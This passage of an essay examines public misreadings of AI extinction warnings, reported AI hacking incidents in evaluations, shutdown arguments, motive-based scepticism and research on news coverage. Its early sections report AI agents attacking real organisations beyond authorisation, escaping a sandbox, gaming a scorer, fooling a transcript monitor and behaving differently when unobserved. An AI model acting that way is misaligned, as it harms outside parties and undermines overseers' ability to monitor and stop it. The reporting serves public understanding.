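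In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, the models had been told to break into a fictional company's computers, and their instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had given them internet access. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It attributed the break-ins mainly to the models' false belief that the real companies they attacked were part of the exercise.

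In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew part of that explanation. The company now thought it should not have inferred what its models believed from what they wrote about their beliefs. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been. When they edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The faults they named were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep going even if somebody might get hurt.

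The assessment found no coordination between agents, no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. In the earlier table's terms, the models behaved more like the machine that cares slightly than the one that hates. Clues that an attack lacked authorisation made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to go through with it. Another model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it continued in most re-runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

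A model can mislead its overseers without planning to, even when it hides nothing. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it read the model's written reasoning and concluded that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

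The findings are the company's own, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. They leave out a separate incident, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Did the models "go rogue"?

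Headline writers mostly wrote as if it did. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, although the statement she quotes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, refers to "a significant security incident". TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) used the word for Anthropic's models, as did SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, although the article under that headline was about recklessness. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) was factually wrong, because the connection was open and Claude hadn't escaped. OpenAI's models had escaped, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

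"Rogue" can mean that a machine did something nobody authorised, which is true of both companies' models. It can also mean that the machine rebelled or turned malicious, which is what Scientific American thought the headlines suggested. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told the magazine. Readers who took the word in the second sense drew a conclusion that the investigators had not reached.

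The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Going rogue* that denying that the models went rogue can also mislead. He quotes a commentator, Buckley, who said that the models hadn't developed their own agenda or attacked Hugging Face "while twirling their digital moustache". Häggström accepts the facts, but the models were trying to maximise a score that OpenAI's engineers had given them, which is close to the classic thought experiment about a machine with a wrong goal. A reader who concludes from "it didn't go rogue" that this isn't what the alignment people were talking about is mistaken.

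Other critics object to describing software as a person at all. Ahmed asked in *‘Going rogue’* (August 2026) whether to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that "rogue" implies an intent that doesn't exist and lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for skipping basic engineering precautions. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth accused the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel of confusing a program with a person after Patel retold the OpenAI incident as a history of rising and falling "civilizations" with "brave comrades".

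Khlaaf's point about responsibility is sound, and Anthropic itself says that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But this doesn't count against the alignment argument, which doesn't require the software to have human intentions. Engineers can blame the poor isolation and still want to know why the model took advantage of it.

Some human vocabulary is hard to avoid, partly because the agents' own messages are full of it. One wrote, "Sacrifice rational." To make progress on cheating the scorer, an agent sometimes had to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something, and Cotra reports that several volunteered and ended their runs early. Agents with an instinct for self-preservation would probably do the opposite. In the alignment argument, avoiding shutdown is a means to a goal, so an agent could accept being stopped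 when this serves the goal better.

### Why not just unplug it?

One respondent to the Rethink Priorities survey, who admitted not fully understanding AI, couldn't see why the computer running it "cannot just be shut off". Gyges made the same case in more detail in November 2026, arguing that people can turn off an AI they are unhappy with because they supply the electricity, hardware and maintenance it needs around the clock. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could obtain its own power, spare parts and guarded warehouse, but thinks we are "nowhere close to that". On this view, so-called rogue systems are ones that somebody forgot to turn off or wasn't watching, and the remedy is to make people watch them, as regulators do with airlines and power plants.

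In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges also argues against the older worry that a program in somebody's basement might improve itself explosively. Today's AI improves by consuming far more power than any basement could supply, so there are at most a few dozen places to watch, and they belong to about five companies. Gyges concedes that this argument is "sort of shaky" on one point, because future computers or algorithms may need far less energy.

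The argument largely holds for present systems. When Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on 23 July, it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Neither Anthropic nor Cotra reports an agent that prevented anyone from shutting it down.

However, people can only switch off an AI in time if they notice what it is doing. The OpenAI agents worked for days before anyone stopped them. Anthropic didn't discover its earliest incident, from January, until August, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first hadn't detected the intrusions themselves. So although Gyges writes that there have been no big incidents since July, one from the autumn might not have come to light yet. In Gyges's favour, companies now watch more closely, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably block the kind of behaviour seen in its break-ins.

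People who warn about future systems think unplugging them will get harder for two reasons. The first is instrumental convergence, which means that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown unless being shut down helps it reach that goal. The second is that the agent could have more than one copy running, which is the simplest precaution against shutdown. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, but running a finished one takes much less, and companies already run the same model in many places to keep their services reliable. Somebody would have to find all the copies to turn the system off.

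The second reason is that useful systems become expensive to turn off. Suppose that shutting down an AI service for a day costs its owner $10 million, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI is about to cause $5 billion of damage, of which the owner would have to pay $500 million. The owner's expected loss from leaving it on is $5 million, so the owner leaves it on, even though the expected loss to everyone is $50 million and it should be off. The AI in this invented example does not resist being shut down. As hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on such a service, a day without it becomes more expensive, and more people have a reason to object to shutting it down.

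Gyges's self-sufficient warehouse is also more than the warnings require. In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents never get their own power supply, because the company keeps running the data centres and paying for the electricity, either unaware of the agents or too dependent on them to stop.

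## Are the warnings a sales pitch or a distraction?

Many people who understand that a machine needn't be evil to be dangerous still distrust the warnings, because some of those who give them work for companies that sell AI. They suspect that talk of extinction advertises the product, leads to rules that favor the biggest companies, or distracts from the harm AI does now. The danger could be real even if all of these suspicions are correct.

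### How an extinction warning could sell software

The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it. AI companies are spending enormous sums on a technology whose profits are still speculative. In his view, they will recover the money only if people use AI for nearly everything, and people will do that only if they think it is extraordinarily capable. Warnings that AI could end civilisation make it sound that capable, and a machine that could do that "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Serazio accepts that the risk can also be real.

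He also points out that Elon Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023 in much the same tone as Coxon's resignation post, and that investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. This is good evidence that the warnings didn't frighten investors away, but weak evidence that they attracted them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT caused the surge of investment and the surge made more people worry about where AI was heading.

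In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations no one else can understand. Journalists, he says, then assume that the people who build AI know best, and rarely ask where their claims come from. Ball doesn't accuse these people of lying, because he thinks they now seem to believe the myth themselves.

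His point about expertise is good, because someone can be excellent at training a model and know little about how a society might lose control of one. His claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to accept, because he traces the warnings to Stephen Hawking and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and neither man had an AI product to sell.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* traces the influence in the opposite direction, from outside the industry into it. It blames two overlapping movements, rationality and effective altruism, whose members took up AI risk early and whose wealthy donors funded hundreds of organisations devoted to it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right,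 the belief in AI risk came before most of the companies' products. The article advises reporters to ask who is giving a warning and who pays for their work, which is sensible for denials as well as warnings.

### Rules that suit the companies already in the lead

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) uses the standard example, the American airline industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly the main routes, approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

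Even honest regulators can protect large companies by accident, because some costs of obeying a rule don't depend on a company's size. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate the rule would cost it less than a tenth of one per cent of its annual revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would lose all of it. A large company might therefore welcome the rule, and a warning about extinction is a strong argument for having one.

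The journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, applies the suspicion to a bill that Anthropic offered to members of Congress in October. According to the Politico report he quotes, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant calls the bill a bad joke. This differs from the usual complaint about regulatory capture, because a threshold that high would rarely stop anyone and so would hardly burden a start-up. Critics who think Anthropic wants weak rules need different evidence from critics who think it wants heavy rules that only it can afford.

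People can make either complaint without doubting that AI is dangerous. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Timothy Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but also that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design the regulation.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He had left Anthropic after about four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which is also preparing to sell stock to the public, so he could benefit if warnings raise the value of every AI company. But few shareholders would want publicity like his post, which accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and prompted Senator Bernie Sanders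 to promise a bill to ban superintelligence, as Fortune reported.

Warning the public about AI can bring attention and career opportunities as well as money. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, had a Wikipedia article within a day, and was considering a career in independent commentary or auditing. The shares he gave up are good evidence that he is sincere, but no evidence that he is right about AI.

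Academics are a better test of whether the warnings are a sales pitch, since most have no product to sell. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander concludes that outside experts are "just as concerned" as those in the companies. He doesn't compare their answers with those of company researchers, so the figures don't quite establish this, but they do show that the worry is common among researchers with little to sell.

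He also argues that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. This counts strongly against the idea that they invented the warnings to raise their share prices. A critic could still agree with Serazio that a belief can be both sincere and profitable. In September, Constantin reported Marks's remark that Anthropic's more senior staff tend to be more worried. This could also support either view, since senior staff usually know more and own more shares.

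Companies also have easier ways to advertise how powerful their products are. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and mentioned that it had begun training a far more powerful one, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic had to describe the danger to investors in October 2026, when it published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before first selling shares to the public. Exaggerating a danger there puts buyers off, and concealing it risks a lawsuit. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 90 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and an admission that the abilities of Anthropic's models may advance faster than its safety measures. The company also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic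 accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter, in order to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic said less about extinction just when it had the most to sell, the opposite of what the sales-pitch reading predicts.

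The sale went ahead on 19 November and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors evidently tolerated the warnings, but nobody can tell from one sale whether they would have paid more or less without them.

### What a motive does to the evidence

A judge gives less weight to a witness who profits from the verdict, but does not conclude that the opposite of the testimony is true. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real, and then hears a warning. How much that estimate should rise depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give the warning if the danger was real than if it wasn't. The numbers in this table are invented.

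| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Loses money by warning | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |

A listener thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real. A disinterested speaker would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. The chance of a true warning is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the chance of a false one is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Since 0.09 is a quarter of the total, the warning should raise the listener's belief to 25 per cent. A speaker who profits from the warning would give it whether or not the danger was real, so the listener's belief should stay at 10 per cent. It should fall below that only if a company were less likely to warn about a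 real danger than about an imaginary one.

A person who suspects the motive behind a warning about AI hasn't misread the warning, and may be right to ignore it when it comes from a company. It is a mistake, however, to treat the motive as evidence that AI is safe, or to assume that discrediting one speaker also discredits academics and people who gave up money to speak.

Many Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and also worry about the danger of AI. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45 per cent had no trust at all in these leaders and 29 per cent had "not so much", a total of 74 per cent. Another 21 per cent had some trust and 3 per cent had a lot. Since 73 per cent of the same respondents were concerned about human survival, at least 47 per cent must have both distrusted the leaders and worried about the danger. Some may distrust the leaders because they are building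 something they themselves call dangerous.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control while racing to build it first, and that it uses its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also accuses the company of lobbying against safety bills and of weakening its safety policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.

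Over a thousand people had signed within a week. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Nate Soares and Roman Yampolskiy, two of the most pessimistic forecasters of extinction, also signed. Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything", so a signature isn't evidence that someone fears extinction. But Soares and Yampolskiy plainly believe in the danger and deeply distrust a company that talks about it. The Center had also organised the one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, so it is hard to see that statement as a favour to Anthropic.

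Serazio thinks the danger is the selling point, whereas the signatories think Anthropic is selling its own trustworthiness. The two views fit together well, since a company can profit by telling customers both that a technology is immensely powerful and that the company is the careful supplier. Anthropic's usual defence is that others would build the technology anyway, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Whether that is a good reason or an excuse, it doesn't affect how dangerous the technology is. Some of the signatories also run AI companies, so the same questions about motive apply to them.

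### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Price, a philosopher, has a stake in the answer too, because he used to direct a centre for the study of existential risk. But the editors' claim is about cause and effect, and researchers can test part of it.

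Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Nobody took part twice. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a catastrophic threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

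Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The first experiment measured only capability, on a scale from 1 to 5. The second measured likelihood and impact, from 1 to 10, and the third measured all of them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report these effects of the catastrophe headlines:

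| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
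| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 such tests would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

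The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms would have fallen, but only one of the seven did. The rating of impact in the second experiment fell by 0.42, narrowly missing statistical significance. It didn't fall again in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The third experiment's unadjusted figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small fall is still possible but one of 0.42 is unlikely. People in that experiment also thought AI more capable of immediate harms than of existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whatever they had read.

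The paper's title is a little stronger than these results. The participants were not a random sample of the public, they read a handful of headlines once, and they answered straight afterwards. They could give both kinds of harm a 10, so they never had to choose between them. The control group read nothing, so the experiment didn't test what happens when stories compete for limited newspaper space. An extinction story may not reduce a reader's concern about biased software, but it could replace a story that would have raised that concern. In a University of Zurich summary, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

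### Money and legislators' time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that ratings by individuals can't show what happens inside a parliament or a funding agency. If a committee holds ten hearings a year and gives three to extinction, it has seven left for other issues such as discrimination, even if every member is as worried about discrimination as before. If public alarm leads it to hold 13 hearings, the other issues still get ten.

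Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of extinction drew European officials away from documented problems such as discrimination, which had been their concern in 2021. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The order of events fits his account, but companies that disliked the law could also have achieved this through ordinary lobbying, without any talk of extinction. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably didn't agree on a plan, and more likely noticed that the extinction story worked.

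He also observes that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by sowing doubt, and that the nuclear industry has always played down its catastrophes. He takes this as a sign of how novel the AI companies' strategy is. It could equally mean that calling your own product deadly is usually bad for business, and that these companies have some other reason for doing it.

Anthropic's draft bill is a more concrete example of the worry that the warnings take up legislators' time. Its power to block a model would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that evades its developer's control, but not discrimination or deepfakes. The bill would have distracted Congress only if members would otherwise have passed a law against the harms it leaves out, which is hard to establish for a single bill. Researchers could learn more by counting hearings and grants on present harms before and after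 the extinction warnings of 2023, and by comparing countries where politicians took up the warnings with those where they didn't.

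## Do news coverage and films cause the misreadings?

Few people read warnings about AI in the original. Most see them in news stories, perhaps illustrated with a robot, and many have seen *The Terminator*. AI researchers often blame journalists and Hollywood for public misreadings. Other researchers have often analyzed the content of news coverage, but they have seldom tested what readers remember or whether the coverage changed their minds.

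### How researchers analyse news coverage

In a media content analysis, researchers sort a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) used this method in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. They searched five American newspapers for articles from 2009 to 2018 that mentioned artificial intelligence, and drew 399 at random so that each newspaper and year had its proper share. Three graduate students recorded each article's topics, the risks and benefits it mentioned, and its frame, or the angle from which the journalist presented the subject, including whether the story dealt with a single event, such as a product launch, or a wider trend. To check their consistency, the students all coded the same 40 articles, and their agreement was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

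Nobody can read tens of thousands of articles this way, so many researchers use software. The simplest sentiment scoring looks up each word in a list of positive and negative words and adds up the scores. If the list gives "saved" +1, "victims" −1 and "disaster" −2, the sentence "The robot saved the victims of the disaster" scores −2, although it describes a rescue. Newer programs make fewer such mistakes, but Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, object that they are often black boxes whose scores are hard to interpret. Even a perfect score would measure only tone, so a calm article that misreports a warning would score higher than an alarming one that reports it correctly.

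None of the content analyses described here checked whether journalists had reported the warnings accurately. An article quoting the Center for AI Safety's sentence word for word and a column saying that robots will exterminate us would both count as mentions of existential risk. The counts show how often readers could have come across the subject, but they don't measure how often it was misread.

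### Coverage before ChatGPT

Some AI scientists believe that journalists frightened the public with negative stories and pictures of the Terminator. Researchers who tested this belief named it the "Terminator Syndrome", because it can terminate a conversation between scientists and the public before it begins. They ran Google's automated sentiment tool over news from 1956 to 2018 and found no evidence that the coverage was negative. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a paper on attitudes to AI in eight countries, cites their result. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of the *New York Times* and found hope for benefits such as better health care but also growing concern about losing control of AI, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026).

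Chuan and her colleagues found a similar balance. Of their articles, 52.9 per cent mentioned at least one benefit and 47.6 per cent at least one risk. Threats were the main subject of 34 articles and science fiction of 15. The students rated discussions of misuse, lost jobs and privacy as more specific than discussions of a threat to human existence. A reader who learns only that AI might threaten humanity has to imagine how, and can easily draw on films to do so.

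Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, the last year before the boom. Benefits were more prominent in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. The journalists' caution was mostly about whether AI worked. Over half of the articles mentioned its technical shortcomings, five mentioned a fear of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A regular reader would have had more reason to think AI was overrated than to fear it.

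The same articles offer some evidence against the suspicion that companies plant frightening stories, at least for that year. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 per cent stressed benefits, compared with 12 per cent of the 41 that quoted nobody with such a stake. Former employees of AI companies appeared in 32 articles, and over half of those stressed costs.

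Yet a 2017 Pew survey, cited by Chuan and her colleagues, found that Americans were already more worried than enthusiastic about machines doing many human jobs. Coverage that leaned towards benefits is unlikely to have caused this worry, unless people remember a few frightening stories longer than many pleasant ones. The content analyses can't rule that out, because they count every article equally.

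### Coverage since ChatGPT

Ryazanov and his colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI published in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, excluding any that required a subscription. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning, a risk or a crime. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

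Two people read 200 sentences from each period to see what the software's labels meant. The software had labeled all of these sentences as being about danger, so the percentages below are shares of such sentences, not of all coverage.

| What the sentence described | Coder | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI as the source of the danger | First | 35% | 64% |
| | Second | 31% | 67.5% |
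| A broad or unspecified threat from AI | First | 13% | 28% |
| | Second | 16% | 30.5% |

Before ChatGPT, most of these sentences did not present AI as the source of the danger, and some presented it as the remedy. Afterwards, about two-thirds presented it as the source. Much of the increase came from mentions of concrete harms such as fraud and abuse, which have nothing to do with alignment. But mentions of vague threats, which leave the most to the reader's imagination, also roughly doubled. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarises a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), which also found more negative newspaper headlines after the launch and reported that journalists often depicted AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control.

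Journalists could also encourage misreadings by writing about AI as if it were a person. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) looked for such language in 240 British articles from 2023 that mentioned generative AI in the headline or opening. She read 20 closely, listed telling words, searched all 240 articles for them and removed false matches by hand. Words from her "Human-Like" frame appeared in 35 articles (14.6 per cent), while words that presented AI as revolutionary appeared in 63.8 per cent. A typical example described ChatGPT as answering questions in a human-like manner. That is a fair description of how a chatbot converses, but it may make it easier to believe that AI has feelings.

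Ryazanov and his colleagues found that sentences describing AI as thinking, knowing or speaking fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent of all sentences about AI. Their software counted ordinary technical phrases, such as an AI that can "learn" from conversations. It also ignored pronouns and human names, so it measured only some of the ways writers describe AI as if it were human. Neither result suggests that journalists were constantly writing about conscious machines.

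Graves-Sandriman found that misinformation and existential threat were the two main concerns in her articles, but existential risk ranked much lower in broader samples. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to summarise and classify every harm mentioned in English-language articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any harm, 50.6 per cent mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9 per cent legal risks such as privacy violations, 14.2 per cent cognitive risks such as over-reliance, and 8.3 per cent unsafe content. Existential risks, which included misalignment and loss of control, came fifth at 7.2 per cent, ahead of only environmental risks.

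That makes about 1,180 articles, just under 3 per cent of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers started from. In a test on 1,060 harms that people had already classified, the software put 14.6 per cent in a plainly wrong category. Errors of this size would not eliminate the large gap between societal and existential risks, but they might change the order of existential risk and unsafe content. Graves-Sandriman ranked existential risk higher, probably because she chose only articles about the newest kind of AI from the year in which the extinction sentence appeared.

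In a companion analysis of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets by political slant. Existential risks appeared in 9.1 per cent of the articles from right-biased outlets and in 6.8 per cent of those from left-biased ones. Both groups wrote about failures of AI systems. Left-biased outlets tended to report that AI was not capable or robust enough, for instance that ChatGPT's guardrails were easy to break, while right-biased outlets concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity or escape its control.

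In YouGov's polls up to September 2026, worry rose among liberals but not among conservatives. If coverage simply produced worry, conservatives should have become the more worried group. The comparison is rough, because the articles end in 2024 and only about 460 of the American ones came from right-biased outlets, but it is a reason to doubt that people absorb whatever their newspapers emphasise.

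The negative tone of AI coverage may also reflect how journalists cover news in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to extract the morals of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were more likely than those from the other regions to teach caution. The study also compared the AI articles with 4,000 that mentioned AI but were about something else. In North America, its statistical model estimated a 33.1 per cent chance of a negative tone for the AI articles and 40.8 per cent for the others. Both figures were far lower in the other regions.

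Piper and Pearman also found that adjusting for tone shrank the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because a story about a real danger is usually both negative and cautionary. Adjusting for tone therefore removes part of the difference in cautionary morals, whatever reason journalists had for writing the stories.

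### What nobody has counted yet

All these samples end by October 2024, almost two years before Coxon's resignation and the hacking disclosures. So far, only commentators have judged the coverage of September 2026. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained more mildly in the *Irish Times* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". The public-radio programme On the Media examined the history of the extinction argument in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

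Bode's description does not fit the news stories examined earlier about Hubinger's estimate. Despite their errors, those stories reported a forecast about future systems, not an announcement that software had become conscious. Other stories may have been worse. A content analysis could easily settle this, because Coxon's and Hubinger's posts are short and public. Coders could mark whether each article in a random sample from that month kept the probability, the period and the speaker. That would be the first count of misreadings in the press, since existing studies have counted topics and moods.

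### What people take from films

Most people have seen a film about AI. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19 per cent of people said they had seen none of a list of films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* reports another survey, in which 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. The second figure is hard to use because it would also include people who watch documentaries or follow computer scientists online.

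The philosopher Stephen Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal have studied the stories themselves. They sorted hopes and fears about AI in fiction and non-fiction into four opposed pairs:

- people might live much longer, but lose their humanity
- machines might free people from work, but make them obsolete
- machines might satisfy every desire, but cut people off from one another
- AI might give its owners power over others, but rise up against them

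Stories of AI uprising come closest to the popular misreading of alignment warnings, because in both the danger is rebellion. When Cave and his colleagues asked British people about eight AI narratives, most of the narratives caused more concern than excitement. They also argue that stories in the English-speaking West tend towards "utopian or dystopian extremes". Their survey recorded reactions to narratives that the researchers presented, so it doesn't show that those narratives were already shaping people's views of AI.

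AI experts are more certain of the effect. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb et al., 2022) reports interviews in which many experts blamed popular culture for polarised views of AI and for distracting people from what the technology can do now. One said the Pinocchio story, in which a made thing becomes like a human, is one of Hollywood's two main narratives, and gave the android Commander Data from *Star Trek* as an example. A story like that could well teach viewers that the turning point comes when a machine becomes aware. But the interviews record what experts believe about the public, and experts have no special knowledge of what other people remember from films.

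Obozintsev's (2018) master's thesis at the University of Delaware, *From Skynet to Siri*, came closer to measuring memory. She analysed a small sample of stories from three newspapers and a cable news network and found that most portrayed AI positively. She also asked students open questions about AI, and their answers suggested that threatening computers and killer robots from films gave them a foundation for understanding it. If so, the students drew on fiction even though the news coverage was mostly favourable. However, one group of students can't show how common this is, and people may name the Terminator because it is a well-known example, not because they expect killer robots.

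### Does exposure change beliefs?

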